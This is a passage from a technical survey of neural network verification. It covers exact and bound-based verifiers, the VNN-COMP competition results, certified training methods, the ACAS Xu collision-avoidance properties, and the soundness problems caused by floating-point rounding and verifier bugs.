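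A better comparison would run every method on the same problems and the same machine. Liu and colleagues came closest to this by writing their own versions of exact and incomplete methods and publishing them together. They could not run all of them on one problem, because some methods accept only certain shapes of input region or output set, and the types of answer differ too. So they sorted the algorithms into six groups and compared running times only within each group. Their versions also differ from the released programs; their Reluplex, for example, searches depth-first and doesn't use the original's tableau. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing related algorithms than for deciding between exact search and relaxation in general.

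### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Most current tools combine the two approaches. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the tools in the 2026 competition, and many of these tools work in the same order. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a coarse relaxation, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only if both fail. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Such tools settle the easy queries with an incomplete bound and use the slower search only for the rest.

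The set of test problems has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (sets of related queries) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks, with 3,618 queries on 553 networks. The time limits average about two and a half minutes per query, far less than the hours that Raghunathan and colleagues complained of in 2018.

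The networks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 min |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 min |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 min |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 min |

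The number of parameters (weights and biases) in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input ranges into small pieces without splitting on neurons.

How many queries a complete verifier settles within such limits depends heavily on the network. NeuralSAT solved every aircraft query in the clause-learning tests. On the photograph classifier with 65,000 neurons, β-CROWN left about two thirds of the images undecided, although it would settle each of them given unlimited time. Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound, helped by its better bounds, left only 2 to 14.5% undecided on five smaller networks. For networks of this kind, completeness is a reason to keep searching, and the quality of the bounds determines how many queries the search settles in time.

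The competition's scoring penalizes wrong answers but not undecided queries. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple to see how many queries need a complete search. It runs a PGD attack, then two versions of CROWN's bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if none of these settles the query, without ever splitting it into cases. SuperSimple finished ninth of thirteen tools, ahead of the complete verifier nnenum, though nnenum was entered in only half of the 24 regular-track benchmarks.

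## Should a network be verified as given or trained to be verifiable?

Someone who can't prove a property of a network can look for a better verifier or train a network that is easier to verify. Katz, Barrett and their co-authors took the first approach, and Raghunathan and colleagues took the second.

### Programs written for proof

Raghunathan and colleagues compared verifying neural networks to verifying computer programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that for almost any property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. Engineers still prove some programs correct, because a programmer can avoid constructions that are hard to reason about and write each part with its proof in mind. Raghunathan and colleagues expected verifying arbitrary networks to remain hard too, but thought training could find networks suited to proof. They hoped that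 better certificates and richer families of networks might one day end the problem of adversarial images.

The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, queries about ReLU networks are decidable, so the obstacle is running time. Second, a programmer can often rewrite a program to make it easier to verify without changing what it computes, whereas training a network to be verifiable changes the function it computes and may make it classify less accurately.

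A manufacturer that has already built and tested a controller has reason to verify it as given, because a proof about a retrained version wouldn't apply to the original. Retraining would also mean repeating the earlier tests, and whoever checks the network may have neither the training data nor permission to change it.

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) also objected on technical grounds that certification methods work well only on networks trained for them, and fail to certify many robust inputs on other networks. Their example was the cross-test between the first semidefinite certificate and Wong and Kolter's linear bound. The second semidefinite relaxation weakened this objection for small networks, and a later change in certified training weakens it further.

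### How certified training works now

Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. The leading methods for ReLU networks train with interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses interval arithmetic to compute the loosest of the common bounds. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN then checks the finished network, so the final proof doesn't depend on the bound used in training.

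Surprisingly, training works best with interval limits, the loosest bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN, for instance, chooses between two lower lines for each ReLU, and a tiny change in a weight can flip the choice and make the bound jump. Interval limits, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

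Training on interval bounds alone restricts a network too much, so current methods mix them with adversarial training. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the lead of the correct class over each wrong class in two ways, once on an image found by an attack and once as the lowest lead that interval arithmetic allows. It trains on

(1 − α) · (lead under attack) + α · (guaranteed lead).

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 under attack, but interval arithmetic guarantees only a lead of −10. With α = 0.01, the mixture is 1.88, which mostly reflects the lead under attack. With α = 0.5, it is −4, so training has to tighten the bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used these two values of α for CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 2/255 and 8/255.

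The resulting loss lies between a lower and an upper bound on the worst case, so it lacks the guarantee that led Raghunathan and colleagues to train on an upper bound. Verification remains sound because the verifier checks the network after training. Complete verification can also certify many more images than incomplete bounds do. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists a published network trained with a similar mixture at 2/255. Incomplete bounds certified 51.35% of the test images, and complete verification raised this to 63.24%. For the corresponding network at 8/255, complete verification added less than one percentage point.

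### The best results on photographs

The table below gives, in per cent, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images ("clean") and certified accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations. Each method trains a separate network for each ε. SABR applies interval bounds to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole permitted region. CC-Dist and AD-CERT also use a "teacher", a network trained only against attacks. CC-Dist trains the new network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer, and AD-CERT trains it to imitate the teacher's class probabilities.

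| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CC-Dist, from De Palma | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| SABR, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 | 64.11 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

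At ε = 2/255, the newer methods have a certified accuracy about nine percentage points higher than IBP's, and they are at least ten points more accurate on clean images. At 8/255, well-tuned IBP comes within half a point of the best newer method for ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled. A 2018 result by Mirman and colleagues supports this conclusion. Xiao and colleagues list its certified accuracy as 35.2%, although on only 500 images and at a slightly smaller ε.

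SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, isn't a ReLU network. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. An attacker can therefore reduce the lead of the correct class by at most 2ε, and any image with a larger lead is safe. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues mentioned networks that are robust by construction as a possible alternative, but knew of no expressive family of them. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such designs, adding artificially generated training images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points in some cases.

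These figures are somewhat optimistic as predictions for new images. Researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set, as De Palma acknowledges doing. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using held-out training images instead, the results were nearly always worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid.

### What the guarantee costs

De Palma compared CC-Dist-trained networks to their teachers, which had the same architecture. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of verification per image.

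| Training and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CC-Dist, 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| Attacks only, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CC-Dist, 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

This strongly supports Raghunathan and colleagues' view. Even after years of improvement, a complete verifier could prove almost nothing about the networks trained only against attacks, although they withstood attacks slightly better than the verifiable ones. The contrast was smaller on TinyImageNet, a harder image collection, at ε = 1/255, where the verifier certified 17.4% of images for the teacher and 32.6% for the CC-Dist network.

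At 8/255, the verifiable network is 23 points less accurate on clean images, but its worst-case accuracy is known to within about one point, while the teacher's could be anywhere from 0 to about 42%. That tradeoff makes sense if attacks are likely or a proof is required, but few people would accept it for a classifier used mostly on ordinary photographs. The gap to the best uncertified networks is even larger. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports a record 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for an uncertified network trained on 300 million generated images.

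### Who still trains against a semidefinite bound

None of the methods compared by De Palma or by Melis and colleagues trains against a semidefinite bound. The closest successors to the 2018 training objective limit a network's Lipschitz constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) enforces such a limit during training and reports needing about a tenth of the time and memory of earlier approaches. It cites a 2022 conference paper, *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*. Work on semidefinite training has therefore continued, but outside the methods that lead on CIFAR-10.

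Semidefinite programming is now mainly a way to verify finished networks, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reviews it in that role. For example, in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) use one semidefinite program per image to cover all the wrong classes, where earlier methods solved one for each class. They also shrink the program by removing some of the active neurons.

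### Training neurons not to switch

Training for verifiability can also help an exact solver. Xiao and colleagues used the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, which is fastest when few neurons can switch. They called a neuron stable if it cannot switch within the permitted region.

To make more neurons stable, they added a penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u · l),

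where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. If l = 1 and u = 3, the neuron is always active and the penalty is close to −1. If l = −2 and u = 2, the neuron might switch and the penalty is close to 1. The obvious alternative, the product of the signs of l and u, would give the optimiser no gradient to follow. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which may mistake a stable neuron for an unstable one but never the reverse, so the penalty reaches every neuron that the solver might have to split.

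They also made the networks sparser, since fewer nonzero weights make the solver's linear programs smaller. The table shows the effect of adding each step in turn for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
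| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + removal of ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each. The others cover all 10,000, with a limit of two minutes each. Sparsity brought most of the improvement, and adding the stability penalty then made verification 13 times as fast. Across three values of ε, the penalty made verification on digits 4 to 13 times as fast and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. A heavier penalty made verification 65 times as fast as with no penalty, but lowered accuracy by one point.

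On CIFAR-10 the speed-up was only 1.6 to 3.7 times. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. But clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Since the network withstood the attack less well, the gain in proofs came from easier verification rather than greater robustness.

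A larger network can withstand attacks on more images but be harder to verify. On digits at ε = 0.3, a larger network trained with the same penalty withstood PGD on 93.25% of images, compared with 92.05% for the smaller one. But the solver proved the larger network robust on only 59.60% of a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 80.68% of the full test set for the smaller one.

Xiao and colleagues intended their method to work with any training procedure and any exact verifier. The method therefore reduces the conflict between the two views. An exact solver can verify a network as given, but its user still benefits if the network was trained with verification in mind.

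### Repairing a network with Marabou

When a query fails, the counterexample shows where the network goes wrong. Wu and colleagues report that researchers have used Marabou to find the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects a given mistake.

Repair swaps the roles of inputs and weights by fixing the input and treating the changes to one layer's weights as the unknowns. Because the values entering that layer are known, its weighted sums are linear in the unknowns, and any later ReLUs are ordinary ReLU constraints. Marabou can then determine whether changing each weight by at most δ makes the network choose the correct class, and a binary search over δ finds the smallest sufficient change.

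Suppose the last hidden layer outputs 2 and 1, and the correct class scores 3.0 while a wrong class scores 3.6. Changing each output-layer weight by at most δ can raise the correct score by up to 3δ and lower the wrong one by up to 3δ. The gap of 0.6 closes at δ = 0.1, so a query with δ = 0.11 is SAT and returns the new weights. A query with δ = 0.09 is UNSAT, which proves that changing these weights by at most 0.09 each cannot correct the classification.

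Changing two layers at once is harder because unknown weights in one layer multiply values that depend on unknown weights in the other. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to several layers and can use any verifier. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the method as cutting the network into consecutive sub-networks and repairing one layer in each. Most other repair methods don't guarantee that their changes are minimal.

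However, correcting one input does not establish the property for the whole region, so the original query has to run again and may return another counterexample. Even a small change in weights may change the network's behaviour a lot, because it affects other inputs too. The survey also describes methods that repair infinitely many points at once, including one that adds a patch to each linear region where the network violates the requirement.

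### Networks one may retrain and networks from others

Training for verifiability suits developers who control the training, know in advance which property they need, and can accept some loss of accuracy. Robustness around images fits these conditions well, because every training image gives an example of the region to protect. Training for verifiability is also the better choice when a system must certify each new input as it arrives. De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow for real-time use, whereas SortNet only needs to compute its scores and compare the top score's lead over the runner-up with 2ε.

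An auditor or customer who receives a finished network needs a verifier that can check it unchanged. Exact search is most promising if the network is small, has few inputs, or has many stable neurons. For larger networks, semidefinite bounds designed for networks trained without them may certify more than linear bounds, although they leave some queries undecided. A customer who sets the terms before training can reduce the risk of undecided queries by requiring the supplier to deliver a network that an agreed verifier can check within a fixed time.

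## Aircraft controllers and handwritten digits: what each group tested and counted as success

Verifying a network requires specifying what it must do. This is fairly easy for an aircraft controller, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and much harder for an image classifier. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a controller, while Raghunathan and colleagues worked on handwritten digits, and each group chose a measure of success that suited its problem.

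### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer system designed to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises whether to turn and how sharply. Its developers calculated this advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware.

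The 45 neural networks that could replace the table need less than 3 MB. There is one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (the aircraft can stay on its course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The lowest score determines the advisory, whereas an image classifier picks the class with the highest score.

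### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have, and for each one Reluplex searched for an input that violated it.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 |
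| φ2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 82,882 |
| φ3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 28,156 |
| φ4 | The same, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | 42 | All proved | 12,475 |
| φ5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 19,355 |
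| φ6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 180,288 |
| φ7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| φ8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 40,102 |
| φ9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 99,634 |
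| φ10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" even after "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 19,944 |

Across 171 combinations of a property and a network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The listed times add up to a little over ten days, of which φ1 took about four and a half, or 2.7 hours per proof.

In φ1, the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at no less than 1,145 feet per second. Under these conditions, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The region for φ7 is much larger and covers every direction, every heading and every distance up to 60,760 feet. Katz and colleagues blamed the timeout on the size of this region and on the particular network.

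Reluplex refuted φ8 by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. φ2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advice, and φ2 applied only to networks whose previous advice was a turn. Such a network may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away, so φ2 demanded something the system did not need.

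Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness around five arbitrarily chosen inputs, with five limits between 0.01 and 0.1 on how much each input value could change. The network was robust at every limit around three of the inputs. Around the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Proofs took much longer at larger limits. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to about four hours at 0.1.

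### Handwritten digits

An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a digit classifier has 784 inputs. Nobody knows how to write inequalities on 784 brightness values that define which images show a 7. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore relied on human labels for particular images. If a person has labelled a test image as a 7, the network must classify every image within ε of it as a 7.

This gives 10,000 properties of the same form for the test set without further work. But each one covers only a small region around one image. At ε = 0.1, moving the digit two pixels to the side takes the image outside that region, because some pixels change from black to white. The certificate therefore doesn't cover this shift, even though a person would still read the same digit.

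The limit ε also has no natural value for a digit, whereas the distances and speeds in the aircraft properties come from how aircraft fly. When Katz and colleagues tested robustness, they expected some inputs to tolerate more change than others and wrote that engineers would have to set the acceptable limit for each input individually. Raghunathan and colleagues applied one limit to every image, which is less realistic but let them summarise the results in one number.

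MNIST's main advantage is that so many researchers use it. A new bound can be tested on the same images and at the same ε as earlier ones, and often on the same trained networks. The Reluplex group later used MNIST for the same reason, when Carlini, Katz and others measured the distance to the closest adversarial example.

### A verdict or an error rate

Katz and colleagues reported a verdict and a running time for each property. A proof of φ3 covers every situation in its region, without sampling. Raghunathan and colleagues reported the certified error over a set of test images and the error under the PGD attack. For the network trained with the first certificate, the certified error was 35% and the PGD error was 15%, so the bound and the attack together left 20% of the images undecided.

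A verdict doesn't show how good the property is, so a reader who saw only that 35 networks had failed φ2 would think them dangerous. A counterexample also doesn't show how much of the region violates the property, so φ8 might fail at a few isolated points or in a large share of situations. The ten properties also cover the system unevenly, since Katz and colleagues checked each of φ5 to φ10 on only one of the 45 networks.

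A more serious limit is that each verdict covers a single piece of advice. An aircraft moves between one piece of advice and the next, so a series of turns that each satisfy the properties could still end in a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with earlier work that identified regions of safe flight for a lookup-table controller. Researchers now treat such questions as a separate problem. Sasaki and co-authors describe a 2026 contest for tools that verify a network together with the moving system it controls, and contrast it with the main verification competition, where tools check the network by itself.

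The certified error combines images that the network misclassifies without any attack, images that an attacker can alter to cause a misclassification, and images that the verifier failed to certify. It is also an average, so a certified error of 20% could mean that every digit is somewhat vulnerable or that the network is reliable on most digits and poor on 4s and 9s. It doesn't include computing time, such as the 25 minutes per image that the second semidefinite bound needed.

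The proof of φ3 applies to any future encounter in its region, whereas a certified error describes only the test images. Each new image needs its own certificate. That certificate can be just as rigorous, but the error rate gives only a statistical estimate of how often the verifier will find one.

### What each method can express

Reluplex accepts any linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, and an SMT solver can combine them with "or". φ6 requires this because its region includes intruders well to the left or well to the right, but none straight ahead. A query can also contain two copies of the same network, which Katz and colleagues used to define a global form of robustness. They asked whether any output score could differ between the copies by more than a set amount when their inputs differ by at most δ. A proof would cover all inputs, but the query has twice as many ReLUs and no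 small region to limit the search, and they succeeded only on small networks.

Researchers have since used Marabou to check whether a robot can get stuck in a loop. They chained several copies of its controller together, with equations for how the robot moves between steps, and asked whether the last state could equal the first. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou found such loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none. Queries can also refer to hidden neurons, for example by requiring a particular one to be active. Applications in *Marabou Tutorial* include controlling network congestion and detecting wildfires.

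Strategy-proofness in the Decima job scheduler is a good example of a property unrelated to small perturbations. Decima uses a graph neural network to decide the order in which a shared computing cluster runs its users' jobs. This kind of network takes a set of linked items as input instead of a fixed list of numbers. A fair scheduler should be strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need.

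The standard file format could not easily represent this network, so the researchers entered its equations and the property through Marabou's programming interface. Marabou inferred the layer structure from the equations, which let it use bound propagation. It proved the property for the vast majority of the job profiles tested and found violations for some. The result is a share of the cases tested, much like a certified error, although the property is one that a cluster's operator would care about.

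The first semidefinite certificate covers only whether an ℓ∞ perturbation can raise one class's score above another's. In the second, Raghunathan and colleagues allow each input its own lower and upper limit, so the relaxation could use the region of φ3 unchanged. Because the relaxation works with products of variables, it can also include quadratic conditions such as an ℓ2 limit.

Reluplex would have to approximate an ℓ2 ball by a shape with flat faces. Marabou 2.0 accepts products of two variables but can only bound them linearly, so its search is not complete for queries that contain them.

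Robustness suits methods based on bounds because the correct class must beat every wrong class, so a verifier can bound each wrong class separately. φ3 requires only that some other advisory beats "clear of conflict", and that advisory may be a left turn in one situation and a right turn in another. If no single advisory beats "clear of conflict" throughout the region, bounding them one at a time can't prove φ3, even when every bound is exact. One could instead add all four conditions for a violation to the semidefinite program and show that no matrix satisfies them together, but Raghunathan and colleagues tested only robustness.

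### Conferences, code and funders

Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex in 2017 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Authors at CAV can submit an "artifact", a package of software and data that a committee tries to run. Katz and colleagues put their program and experiments online. Marabou 2.0 also appeared at CAV, and Wu and colleagues archived an artifact for it. Their appendix lists the result, time and memory for individual queries, so readers can see where the new version was slower and where it was faster.

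Raghunathan and colleagues published at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, in 2018. They shared their code, but their main evidence is a comparison with rival methods on a common dataset. For example, the cross-test with Wong and Kolter revealed a weakness in both early bounds that neither group would have found by testing only its own network.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, but ran only Reluplex on the ten properties. They had few specialised verifiers to compare it with, since earlier ones could handle only very small networks. The results on the ten properties therefore show what Reluplex could do, but not how much better it was than the alternatives on realistic questions.

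The Reluplex paper acknowledges a grant from Intel, and the first semidefinite paper acknowledges awards from the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project.

### One competition for both traditions

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has given all kinds of verifiers the same problems. Each problem consists of a network in ONNX, a widely used file format, and a property in VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. Barrett co-writes the SMT-LIB standard. Aircraft properties and image robustness can both be written in VNN-LIB, with robustness expressed as a query that uses "or" to cover every wrong class that could win.

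The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses either more processor cores or a graphics processor. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to commit to their settings before the organisers released the final test sets. This guards against choosing settings by their results on the test images, a common habit in certified training.

The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, and the others receive points in proportion to their results. A benchmark with 12 queries about control systems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080 queries about classifying sentences. Ladner and colleagues report that the teams vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and that many teams propose their own.

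The ACAS Xu properties are still in use. The competition checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and each of the other properties on one network, which gives 186 queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2017 Reluplex needed hours for many of them. Researchers at George Mason University now build harder queries from some of the aircraft queries. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can switch between active and inactive. Two more aircraft benchmarks were new in 2026.

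Marabou came second of seven tools in 2023 and was the best of those that did not use a graphics processor. It solved 594 queries, compared with 721 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 452 for NeuralSAT, the third-highest count. Wu and colleagues acknowledged a considerable gap between Marabou and the tools that used graphics processors, especially on larger networks, and planned to add graphics processor support. Marabou did not compete in 2026, although a benchmark from its team remained in the main track and Haoze Wu was one of the organisers.

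Duong and co-authors note that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. It won again in 2026, when these were the leading results in the main track:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

The top eight tools all ran on machines with a graphics processor. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. A small team with an AI assistant can now come close to a verifier developed over years.

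The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, which may have helped it. But Vibecheck solved nearly as many queries, so the choice of benchmarks probably doesn't explain most of its lead over the other tools.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries, but this doesn't mean that networks are now 94% verifiable. For the benchmark with photographs in 100 classes, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could already certify. They also kept only enough images with known adversarial examples to make up about 18% of the queries. Such filtering makes the benchmark better at separating good verifiers from mediocre ones. It also means that nobody can convert the share of solved queries into a certified error for the network.

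None of the 13 tools' descriptions in 2026 mentions semidefinite bounds. This is striking for α,β-CROWN, because Huan Zhang advises its team and co-authored SDP-CROWN. The competition's format is probably part of the reason. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express general linear constraints, let alone the quadratic constraint that defines an ℓ2 ball, so most queries use boxes rather than the ℓ2 balls on which SDP-CROWN has shown its advantage. The time limits also rule out the older, slower semidefinite methods.

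Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which the competition introduced in 2026, allows nonlinear constraints and properties that involve several networks. Every benchmark in the main track already has a version in the new format, and the organisers want to use only that format in 2027. Someone could then propose a benchmark with ℓ2 perturbations, where semidefinite bounds would have a better chance of doing well.

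## How far a verified result can be trusted

The soundness proofs for Reluplex and for the semidefinite bounds assume exact real numbers. The programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation to about 16 significant digits in double precision, or 7 in single precision. Because of this rounding, a verifier can produce a wrong result about the network's equations. A deployed network usually runs in floating-point arithmetic too, so its outputs can also differ from the values those equations give.

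### Rounding errors in Reluplex

Katz and colleagues note that a large query can need millions of pivots. Each pivot rewrites the tableau with rounded numbers, so errors accumulate.

After every 5,000 pivots, the Reluplex program measured the accumulated rounding error by recalculating the originally basic variables from the original equations and adding up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots, which accumulates less error than the long series in the search. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

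Katz and colleagues said that these safeguards raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness. If two bounds contradict each other by less than the accumulated error, the UNSAT answer may be wrong. They suggested that future work could replay solutions in exact arithmetic or produce proofs that a separate program could check. Jia and Rinard note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that other researchers had seen occasional wrong results from both Reluplex and the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues.

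### The verified network and the network that runs

Even a verifier with exact arithmetic can be wrong about the network in use, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, since the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two software libraries that add in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same weights.

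Jia and Rinard exploited such differences to refute guarantees from the mixed-integer solver. They darkened an image until the solver could only just prove it robust, then found the perturbation that brought a wrong class's score closest to the correct one's. They made tiny random changes to the perturbed image until rounding errors changed the classification, which produced an adversarial example that the solver had ruled out. They had to attack each of several CPU and GPU implementations separately because each rounds differently.

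The attack needs an image at the very edge of a guarantee, so rounding is unlikely to overturn a certificate with a comfortable margin on an ordinary network. The danger is greater when the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built networks on which rounding misled CROWN. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic where they run. A sum like the one above could trigger the change. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that a guarantee for the deployed network is much harder to compute than one for its equations.

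One remedy is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes checking networks written in C with general software verifiers, which can reason about each rounding step. Even the best of these tools failed on a large majority of the benchmark. Jia and Rinard mention another option, quantized networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

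### Wrong answers from current verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which are hard to notice because nobody knows the correct answer to many difficult queries. In the 2023 competition, Marabou marked every query about a set of vision transformers (a type of image network) as proved, and no other entrant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

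Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built queries with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. For each of a set of inputs, they chose a nearby point and trained a network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to keep the network correct on other nearby points. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, 206 in total across 26 small networks. Each counterexample disproves a robustness property, so any verifier that claims to prove that property is wrong.

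The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers and 10 on a network with tanh neurons. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave up to 10 false proofs, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small windows of an image. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which wrongly assumed that the windows never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers fixed the mistake after seeing the test cases. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, though neither could run the vision transformers. No tool gave a false proof on the fully connected or plain convolutional ReLU networks.

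The shared library is a reason not to trust a result just because two verifiers agree. The competition has the same problem, since its organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in which every query has a counterexample. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These totals don't separate false proofs from counterexamples that a tool claimed but failed to supply.

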